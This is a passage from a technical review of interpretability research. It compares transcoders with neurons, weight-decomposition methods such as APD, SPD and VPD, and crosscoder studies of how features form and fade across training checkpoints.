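Removing the 24 poorly matched latents alone had no noticeable effect. In the table, however, removing the well-matched latents lowers accuracy by 19 points, and removing the other 24 as well lowers it by another 45. The poorly matched latents may act as a backup, carrying enough of the sum to keep accuracy fairly high when the others are gone. This makes it hard to accept the team's view that they are artefacts of incomplete training. The experiment shows that the transcoder found the known circuit, but spread part of it over latents that don't correspond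 to individual neurons.

The same pattern appears in the character counting needed to predict line breaks. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest latents for a position in the line follow the activity of a single neuron.

### What transcoders add

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons on common word pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder latent and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. The passage that most activated the chosen unit contained the pair for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

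Neurons nevertheless scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 at detecting the pairs. A unit can therefore help detect something without representing it specifically. This casts doubt on the neurons' success in a broader test, where they matched or beat transcoders at detecting properties such as sentiment and language across 113 classification tasks.

The result on word pairs also depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen3 4B, the result was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to reconstruct well with various subsets of its latents and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, only slightly above the 0.6% for the model's neurons.

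Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a mixed neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to words that sound alike, such as "red" and "Ted". One TopK transcoder had two latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". The decoder of one of them is roughly

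$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4$$

where $n_1$ is the output direction of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, $n_2$ that of the colour neuron, and the other two belong to less active neurons. The sum has a similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. Combining the neurons gives a cleaner description than any of them does separately, which is what dictionaries are meant to do. On the same prompt, though, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder's graph contained only latents related to these neurons one at a time, including a copy of the mixed one.

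Attribution graphs built from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons when between 10 and 100 units were active per token. Graphs built from the team's own TopK transcoders did not score higher than the neuron graphs in this range.

Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how closely the model's own representation of the word pairs and the concept "red" matches the transcoder's. They also limit their conclusions to dense models, in which every neuron is available on every token, and mostly to single-layer transcoders. Their interpretability measures are all automated, and they tested faithfulness only through derivatives, without checking whether transcoders respond to interventions as the MLP does.

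### A model with known units

In ordinary models nobody knows the true features, so a latent that matches no neuron could be an artefact or a real feature. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina's Sparse Transformer removes this uncertainty because each layer has 8,192 sparsely active neurons, which are the units a dictionary should recover. A transcoder recovered these neurons' output vectors with an average similarity of 0.71, better than an SAE did.

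The transcoder was less accurate about what activates each neuron. Its encoder rows had an average similarity of only 0.56 with the true input vectors, while 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. Korznikov and colleagues had given the transcoder the right number of latents and the right number active, which no one could do for an ordinary model. Errors in the decoder columns and encoder rows both carry over into the fixed links between latents.

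The known units are also meaningful. A language model described neurons and then predicted their activity from the descriptions. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the Sparse Transformer and 61% of the time for an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The circuits are small, too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat", and removing them cuts that probability by four fifths. Across 16 such prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to preserve 95%.

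Small circuits can still be incomplete. When the next word is "mirror", three neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction, but removing them leaves 90% of the word's probability, because other neurons support the same word. A circuit that keeps the behaviour when everything else is turned off is therefore not always the one the model depends on.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has eight times as many. For a typical sparse-layer neuron, 80% of the associated activity in the MLP fell on about 20 neurons. Each MLP neuron in turn drew on about 150 sparse-layer neurons. One MLP neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two kinds of continuation after particular words.

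Because of this experiment, we can conclude less from a latent's failure to match a neuron. A feature spread evenly over 20 neurons with perpendicular weights has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ to each, so a latent that recovered it perfectly would count as unmatched. The model here was trained only for compression, so it is unknown whether large models pack features this way. Still, the case against unmatched latents has to rest on their weak agreement with the Jacobian and their instability, and the recurring JumpReLU latents weaken the argument from instability.

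A model trained to imitate an MLP can also be accurate without recovering the MLP's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLPs to copy the one in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the original width left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 72.6% of the neurons. A copy an eighth as wide left 15.2% unexplained and recovered 0.9%, although it had enough neurons to recover 12.5%. Published dictionaries commonly leave about that much variance unexplained.

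### Models trained to be sparse

Training models whose neurons are already readable could avoid the problem. In the small range of sizes Korznikov and colleagues tried, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. Their models have five layers and were trained only on children's stories, so it is unknown how many more neurons a general-purpose model would need.

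Other attempts restrict different parts of the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of nonzero weights, which gives compact circuits that people can inspect. Elhage and colleagues had earlier tried an activation function that lowers average neuron activity, but warned that it may hide mixed meanings without removing them. These models can be useful for testing dictionaries, but a circuit found in one doesn't explain how an ordinary model does the same task.

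Mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading open models, are already sparse. To save compute, they divide each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few on each token. In the word-pair test, neurons in one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, had the pair in their top passage 20.1% of the time, far more often than neurons in the dense models. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 units once each is split by sign, roughly the size of a typical dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one of these layers, its latents matched only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise against using transcoders on such models because a dictionary of the usual size has little room for anything beyond the neurons themselves.

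## Decomposing weights instead of activations

Like circuits made of neurons, parameter decomposition keeps the model's own weights, but it divides them along new lines, into components that need not coincide with neurons, attention heads or layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for such a division:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
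2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Each component is simple, which in practice means that it has low rank and touches few layers.

Weight decomposition aims for components that are faithful, minimal and simple. Faithfulness means that the components together match the network's weights, which is a stricter condition than matching its outputs. Each component is meant to represent a step in the network's algorithm, whereas a latent in a sparse dictionary represents a property of the input.

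### Two parts of one matrix

A rank-one matrix has the form $u v^\top$. It takes the dot product of its input with $v$ and outputs that multiple of $u$, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. Suppose a layer multiplies a French signal $x_1$ and a law signal $x_2$ by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

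On a French text that isn't about law, the input is $(1, 0)$. The first part outputs $(1, 1)$ and the second outputs zero, so deleting or halving the second part changes nothing. On the input $(0, 1)$, the two parts switch roles.

Other ways of dividing $W$ fail one of the requirements. Splitting $W$ into its two rows also gives rank-one parts that add up to $W$, but each input needs both rows. Keeping $W$ whole requires only one component per input, but that component has rank two, so the decomposition explains nothing.

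Parameter decomposition can handle superposition because it can split a matrix into more components than the matrix's rank. For example, the three directions in the SAE example, which are 120 degrees apart, can form the columns of a matrix with two rows. Using one component per column gives three components, whereas singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, finds at most two.

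### Choosing components by gradient

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a fixed number of components, each the size of the network, and trains them with three losses. The first is the squared difference between their sum and the original weights. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on each input, runs the network with only the $k$ components with the largest estimates, and penalises any difference from the original output. The third penalises the singular values of those $k$ components to reduce their rank.

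The tests used toy networks with known mechanisms. One network represents 40 features in 10 dimensions, and its mechanisms should be the 40 columns of its weight matrix. APD found components that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns (average cosine similarity 0.996) but were about 6% too short. Another network computes 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons, so each function has to use several. APD found a component for each function, using roughly the same neurons as the function does in the network. When Braun and colleagues deleted half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. Sometimes the error rose sharply, because some components also helped compute a second function.

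APD is impractical for real models. If the number of components grows with the size of the network, memory use can grow with the square of the number of weights. The results also depend heavily on $k$, which nobody would know in advance for a language model. Finally, gradient-based estimates of the effect of completely removing a component can be wrong.

### Removing components at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems. Its method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents $u_c v_c^\top$, which take far less memory. For each subcomponent, a small network learns to predict its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means the subcomponent can be partly or fully removed on input $x$ without changing the output.

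Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, and one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{sum} + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\, f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_2\, \mathcal{L}_{layer} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

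$\mathcal{L}_{sum}$ is the squared difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the weights. $D$ compares the output of the masked weights $W'$ with the original output. $\mathcal{L}_{layer}$ makes the same comparison with only one matrix masked at a time, which is less noisy. The last term pushes importances towards zero.

Network B, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, shows why the masks vary independently. On the input $(1, 0)$, both neurons output 1 and cancel. If each neuron is a component, deleting both leaves the output at 0, so neither would count as needed under a test that deletes all unused components at once. With random masks of 0.9 and 0.2, the output becomes 0.7 instead of 0, so both neurons have to count as important.

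The masks also discourage components that are too narrow. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector, which takes two rank-one subcomponents. With a third for the common input $(0.71, 0.71)$, the layer would need only one subcomponent for that input instead of two. But the output would be up to twice as large as it should be whenever the masks left the other two on, and the three would no longer add up to the original matrix. In toy networks with such a copying layer, SPD found exactly as many subcomponents as the layer has dimensions, while APD failed.

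SPD recovered the 40 columns with a similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1%. On the network with 50 neurons, the two methods decomposed the MLP's output matrix differently. APD had divided it into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are all active together, so the matrix acts as a single unit that copies the neurons' results back into the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's decomposition is correct and that APD's resulted from a badly chosen $k$. Both methods train their components to add up to the same matrix, so a correct sum could not show which decomposition was right.

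SPD can also wrongly split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function when the importance penalty $\beta_3$ is too high. The reconstruction losses then rise, which at least gives a warning. Results for networks with several layers also varied with the random starting weights.

### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman and colleagues take a different route with local loss landscape decomposition (L3D). They decompose the gradients that show how changes to the weights would affect the output. For each input $x_i$, L3D picks the output $y_r$ of another random input and computes the gradient of the divergence $D(f(x_i, W), y_r)$ with respect to the weights. This gradient is the direction in weight space that moves one output away from the other fastest. L3D then treats gradients much as an SAE treats activations:

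$$\nabla_W D \approx V_{out}\, \Lambda\, V_{in}\, \nabla_W D$$

Each column of $V_{out}$ is a subnetwork, a low-rank direction in weight space. $V_{in}$ converts the gradient into one number per subnetwork, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest numbers, and $V_{out}$ rebuilds the gradient from them.

On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, the subnetworks matched the five features, though 19% of the gradient remained unexplained. Interference between features that occur together probably accounts for much of that. For a deeper network that squares each of five inputs, the error was 32%. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mostly changed that subnetwork's output, and other outputs shifted only after large moves.

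Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model into 100 subnetworks. One subnetwork strongly affects the word after "Once upon", and another affects the word after "Thank". They could interpret most of the subnetworks from the text each one affected, but the reconstruction error was 40%.

L3D does not require its subnetworks to add up to the weights, so it can't account for the model as a whole the way APD and SPD try to. Like attribution patching, it relies on gradients, which can miss the effects of larger changes.

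### A whole language model

Before 2026, the largest use of SPD on a language model covered a single layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), changes SPD in three main ways.

Training uses adversarial masks as well as random ones, because random sampling would rarely produce the masks that damage the output most. Gradient ascent searches the permitted masks for such a mask, and the loss penalises the damage it causes.

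Second, a remainder term holds whatever a matrix's subcomponents miss, so the subcomponents and the remainder add up to exactly the original matrix. Training keeps the remainder small and treats it as unnecessary to the model's computation on any input.

Third, a new penalty grows with how often each subcomponent is important. Two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction can share one subcomponent, because $u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u (v_1 + v_2)^\top$. If the mechanisms are never needed together, the ordinary importance penalty is the same whether they share a subcomponent or have one each. The new penalty multiplies a subcomponent's total importance $n$ by $\log_2(1 + n)$. It is $14 \log_2 15 \approx 54.7$ for a shared subcomponent needed on 14 tokens, but $2 \times 7 \log_2 8 = 42$ for two separate ones needed on 7 tokens each. Some decompositions had contained subcomponents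 with one meaning for positive inputs and another for negative ones, like the gated neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski split in two.

About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were important on each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks when the remainder is left out. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

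| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Important ones in full, others at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 11.8 |

The account a person would read, in the last row, describes a noticeably weaker model, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents must matter in combination.

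The problem is worse with adversarial masks. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so some permitted combinations of removals destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but then how much robustness to require is a matter of judgement.

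### VPD compared with transcoders

The same team trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on this model and replaced all four MLPs at once. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, whether the team counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When the team gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had an advantage. It still performed better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

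In the interpretability test, a language model had to identify the one passage that does not activate a unit among several that do. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once importances below 0.1 were ignored, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output.

VPD and transcoders differed most clearly when the dictionary size changed. VPD kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents as the number available rose from half to four times the standard. Transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000, and a further check confirmed that the larger transcoders were splitting existing latents into narrower ones. VPD's stable count is good evidence that the number of components depends more on the model than on the researcher's choice of dictionary size, although it comes from one small language model.

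### Attention across several heads

VPD handles attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices, and a subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer. As in query–key attribution, the attention score in head $h$ is a sum over pairs, here pairs of subcomponents. Leaving aside the rotation that encodes position, it is

$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c, c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

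where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The model's second attention layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes only 720 pairs per head, though this is a small model.

One pair in this layer makes the model attend to recent tokens. Its interaction is strong at short distances in several heads, so someone studying only the one that looks like a typical previous-token head would have missed part of the mechanism. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. Another pair responds to "it" followed by a form of "to be".

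### Larger models, weaker guarantees

VPD has to run the whole model with many different masks, and its training signal must travel back from the final output through every later layer. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, avoid this by training on one matrix's own output. Their method, ASPD, approximates $Wx$ by

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

where each gate $g_c$ is 1 if a particular latent of a sparse dictionary is active and 0 otherwise. The dictionary learns at the same time to reconstruct the residual stream, which ties every weight component to a latent that people can try to label.

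ASPD was applied to single matrices in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. On Gemma, a judge picked out the odd passage 62% of the time for ASPD components. For VPD components the rate was 20%, which is no better than chance. VPD's components also overlapped far more in the tokens that activated them. The chance-level score suggests that VPD's training failed in this setting, so the comparison is better evidence of how hard VPD is to train in deep models than of what a successful run would find. Adding ASPD's local loss to VPD improved its results, but they remained worse than ASPD's.

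In GPT-2 small, ASPD also recovered known steps in how the model completes "John gave a book to" with "Mary" when both names appeared earlier. It found components that detect the repeated name, "John", and linked them to a later head that steers attention away from that name.

The tradeoff is that ASPD drops the losses that make components add up to the weights and withstand independent removal. Cao and colleagues report that including these losses had mixed or negative effects, but their main metrics measure readability and overlap, not whether the sum is correct. They also note that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, since each active latent applies a rank-one matrix, apart from its bias, so the two approaches differ little without the sum requirement.

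| Method | Largest language model | Part decomposed | Do components add up to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | None, only toy networks | All or most matrices | Approximately |
| L3D | 8 million parameters | One attention block | Not required |
| SPD | GPT-2 small | One layer | Approximately |
| VPD | 67 million parameters | All attention and MLP matrices | Exactly, with the remainder |
| ASPD | Qwen3-8B | One matrix | Not required |

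### Computations that cancel

If the components sum to the original weights, then switching them all on reproduces the original model's output on every input, including unfamiliar ones. A decomposition of network B therefore gives 1 at $(2, 1)$, where the one-latent transcoder predicted 2. But an explanation uses only the components that a learned function marks as important, and that function's predictions are not guaranteed to hold on text unlike its training data.

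Labelling also remains difficult. Both subcomponents in the recent-token pair are important on more than 96% of tokens, so researchers can learn almost nothing about them from the text that activates them. Automatic labels left out the fact that some query subcomponents respond to a token's position at the start of a text. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents to describe a mechanism that spans several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method for this but seldom used it in their own analyses.

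Even perfect importances can leave out a computation that took place. Random masks exposed the cancellation in network B because each neuron was its own component. Suppose instead that the input weights are divided by signal, so that one component carries $x_1$ to both neurons and another carries $x_2$ to the second, and that the two output weights form a single component. On $(1, 0)$, weakening the $x_1$ component weakens both neurons equally, so they still cancel. Every mask gives the correct output of 0, so no component counts as important, although both neurons are active. The importance penalty favours this division because it needs three components in total over the four training inputs, while dividing the input weights by neuron needs at least four. The weights of the $x_1$ component do show that it feeds both neurons, but the component would not appear in a list of important components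 for $(1, 0)$, so a reader of that list would have no reason to inspect its weights.

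## How features form during training

A dictionary fitted to a finished model doesn't show when the model learned each feature. The latents that Pythia-70M uses for verb agreement could date from the first few thousand steps of training or from the last. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints saved during training. Pythia has 154 public checkpoints, from the random starting weights to step 143,000.

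Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint and comparing their latents can give a misleading picture of which features the model gained or lost. The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to match them between SAEs, usually by direction. Even SAEs trained on the same activations differ if they start from different random weights, so a latent may be missing from a later SAE by chance. The model can also move a feature to a new direction while continuing to represent it, and matching by direction would then count one feature as lost and another as gained.

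### One code for all checkpoints

A crosscoder runs the same text through all the checkpoints and computes one set of latents from all their activations together. Let $x_c$ be the activation vector at checkpoint $c$ for a given token. Then

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{enc}^c\, x_c + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{dec}^c\, z + b_{dec}^c$$

A latent has the same activation $z_i$ for every checkpoint but a separate decoder vector $d_i^c$ for each one, so it can rotate or grow during training and still keep its number. The basic loss is

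$$\sum_c \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i^c\|$$

The decoder vectors can have any length here, unlike those of most SAEs. The penalty shortens a vector that does little to reduce the error at its checkpoint, so the length, or norm, indicates how strongly the checkpoint represents the feature. The relative decoder norm compares two checkpoints:

$$\frac{\|d_i^{2}\|}{\|d_i^{1}\| + \|d_i^{2}\|}$$

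Suppose a latent for plural nouns has a decoder norm of 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.9 at the later one. Its relative norm is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, so it belongs mostly to the later checkpoint. When its activation on a token is 2, it adds a vector of length 0.2 to the earlier checkpoint's reconstruction and one of length 1.8 to the later checkpoint's. The relative norm would be the same if the decoder norms were 0.01 and 0.09, and it would be the same whether the feature formed suddenly or gradually between the two checkpoints.

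### From word fragments to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints where the model's activations or its accuracy on subject–verb agreement changed sharply.

| Model | Tokens of training at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
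| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

A latent can have a large decoder norm without affecting agreement, so they also estimated its indirect effect at each checkpoint, using integrated gradients to approximate the effect of setting it to zero. The relative indirect effect is the size of this effect at one checkpoint divided by the total across all checkpoints. The table gives these shares for some of Pythia's latents.

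| What activates the latent | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. The model seems to have learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" first, at around 1 billion tokens, and agreement across a distracting clause by 4 billion. Accuracy then levelled off, but latents for broader grammatical categories kept appearing, so the model changed how it did the task even after it had learned to do it.

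Early in BLOOM's training, many latents responded to only one language. At 6 billion tokens, for instance, one latent responded only to English main verbs. By 341 billion tokens, languages shared more of their ten most important latents, especially languages written in the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the latents Hindi shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

The relative indirect effect ignores the sign of an effect. A latent that helps the model choose the right verb at one checkpoint and hurts equally at another scores 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both. Bayazit and colleagues also note that their labels are partly subjective and that the choice of checkpoints affects the conclusions.

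### Thirty-two snapshots of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) got a finer timeline by training crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They tracked each latent's decoder norm through training and found two main patterns. Some latents are present in the random starting weights, and their norms drop and recover at around step 128, then slowly decay. These are probably the single-token latents that Heap and colleagues found in untrained models. Most of the others begin to form at around step 1,000.

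Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 comes at about 2 billion tokens. This falls between the 1-billion and 4-billion-token checkpoints, where Bayazit and colleagues found that agreement improved. The similar timing is more convincing because the two studies used different sizes of Pythia and different text.

Most latents' directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, so matching latents between separate SAEs by direction would have failed. The crosscoder treats the two directions as one latent because they help reconstruct the activations on the same tokens. This doesn't prove that the model uses them for the same purpose. After step 1,000 the directions rotate more slowly, and most latents that emerge persist for over 60% of the snapshots.

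More complex features tend to form later. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which respond to repeated sequences, and latents that depend on wider context arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the complexity of 100 random latents from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the step at which each latent peaked, so rated complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

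Ge and colleagues also traced subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Latents for plural nouns formed before latents for the phrase between noun and verb. The largest effect alternated among one latent for such phrases and two for their endings. At snapshots throughout training, removing a few tens of latents disrupted performance on the task, and keeping only a few tens preserved it.

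Prediction loss falls fastest before most of these latents exist. During that period, the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of single words and adjacent pairs, and its loss approaches the lowest value that such statistics allow. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. They also estimated how much of the activation space the latents occupy, allowing for overlap. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. This timing fits their proposal, but they did not test the proposal by changing how the model trains.

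### Learning to express a feature

A model can represent a property before its outputs show it. The model must also learn its output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and turns the final vector into token scores. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a crosscoder to these rows, with one shared code per token and one decoder for each of 32 checkpoints. This method needs only the saved weights and no text.

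In three sizes of Pythia, the output matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The researchers combined six measures of change and compared their joint peak with the peaks produced by randomly shifting each measure in time. The peak stood out in Pythia but not clearly in OLMo-2-7B ($p = 0.12$). They also tested whether a linear probe could identify 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix. Median accuracy rose from chance (0.499) with random weights to 0.874 in the finished model, and most of the largest gains came between steps 128 and 1,000.

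By step 512, a probe could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's final vectors. The model's accuracy at choosing between two verb forms was still at chance, and replacing its output matrix with one from any other intermediate checkpoint didn't improve it. The vectors encoded the subject's number, but not along the directions that separate the two verbs' scores.

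This complicates the dates from Bayazit and colleagues, because indirect effects on the verb also pass through the output matrix. A latent with almost no effect at 1 billion tokens (about step 512) may already have existed then. Decoder norms for activations don't have this problem.

To test what sets the timing, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. The median latent peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal learning rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The gap between what the vectors contained and what the model expressed also closed latest in the slowest run. Final losses differed by at most 0.06. The models had only 31 million parameters and the team trained each one once, but the results are direct evidence that a training setting can change when an ability appears without changing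 much about the finished model.

### How features fade

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn tasks one after another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven et al., 2026) describes this in terms of features. A feature's direction can rotate towards those of other features, its vector can shrink, or later layers can keep reading the old direction after the feature has moved. The last problem is repairable because the information is still there.

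They measure how much room a feature has by its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature's vector and $j$ runs over all features, including $i$. If $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, feature 1 has a capacity of 1/1.36, or 0.74. If it fades to $(0.5, 0)$, its capacity falls to 0.41, because the overlap with feature 2 now matters more. If the two were perpendicular, fading would leave the capacity at 1 until the feature vanished.

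In the toy model, training on a new task does not directly change features that the task never activates, though weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks unused weights, can still weaken them. The features most at risk are those that the new task activates but uses differently or does not need.

Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five image-classification tasks in sequence and fitted a crosscoder to the five resulting models. The decoder norms of a task's most important latents rose while the model learned that task and fell during later ones. To test whether the old classifiers failed only because the features had changed direction, they built new classifiers from the latents' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shares features with the second, but barely helped on the others, so the fading of features seems to be the main cause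 of forgetting. In two earlier layers, features instead gained capacity. Features overlapped more when a single classifier had to cover all the classes. Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary, and nobody knows whether language models forget in the same way.

### Differences that the dictionary creates

A crosscoder's training can make a feature seem absent from a model that has it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happened in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

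The L1 penalty can shrink a weak decoder vector to zero. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and the feature it represents has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. For strength $a$ and decoder norm $n$, the loss is $(a - n)^2 + \lambda n$, which is smallest at $n = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the norm is 0.75 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, the same as it would be if chat training had created the feature.

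The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two latents, one for each model. A single latent with an activation of 1 and norms of (1, 1) has a penalty of $2\lambda$. Two latents with norms of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an activation of 1, have the same total penalty, so splitting the feature does not change the loss.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well each "chat-only" latent could help reconstruct the base model's activations. By this measure, most of the 3,176 such latents in their L1 crosscoder were not specific to chat. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem, because it has no penalty on decoder norms and a split feature uses up two of the limited number of latents that can be active. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that standard training doesn't enforce exclusivity, and that researchers infer it afterwards from the norms.

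The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. A feature that is only beginning to form can have a decoder norm of zero, which makes it seem to appear later and grow more suddenly than it did. Bayazit and colleagues use the L1 form of the loss, and measuring indirect effects doesn't avoid the problem, since removing a latent has no effect at a checkpoint where its decoder vector is zero. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong contributions but can still suppress weak ones. This kind of shrinkage could also exaggerate the fading in the vision transformer.

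The results also depend on which checkpoints are included. In the main dictionary that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia-1B's output matrix, 24% of the latents peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. The early latents may reflect something real in the first 256 steps, but they are not evidence that features generally decay later in training.

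A latent in a crosscoder's shared code may depend on only a few of the crosscoder's inputs. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (*fmxcoders*, 2026) studied crosscoders that cover eight layers of one model instead of several checkpoints. They set one layer's input to zero at a time, measured how much each latent's activation changed, and divided the sum of the changes by the largest. A latent that depended equally on all eight layers would score 8, and one that depended on a single layer would score 1. The average was about 2, but the same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7. Most latents therefore took their value from one or two layers but wrote to nearly all eight.

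If this also happens across checkpoints, the finished model could largely determine when a latent is active. The decoder for an early checkpoint would then learn whatever that checkpoint's activations have in common on the tokens where the latent is active. For a latent that responds to "woman", this could be little more than the token's starting vector, yet the feature would appear to be already present, judging by the decoder norm. Ge and colleagues compared decoder norms with linear probes and consider the norms a reasonable proxy, but a probe can also pick up such correlations. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the average dependence by linking the weights for different layers and hiding some layers at random during training. A similar test that hides one checkpoint at a time would show whether the concern applies to training histories.

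### Linking mechanisms to training data

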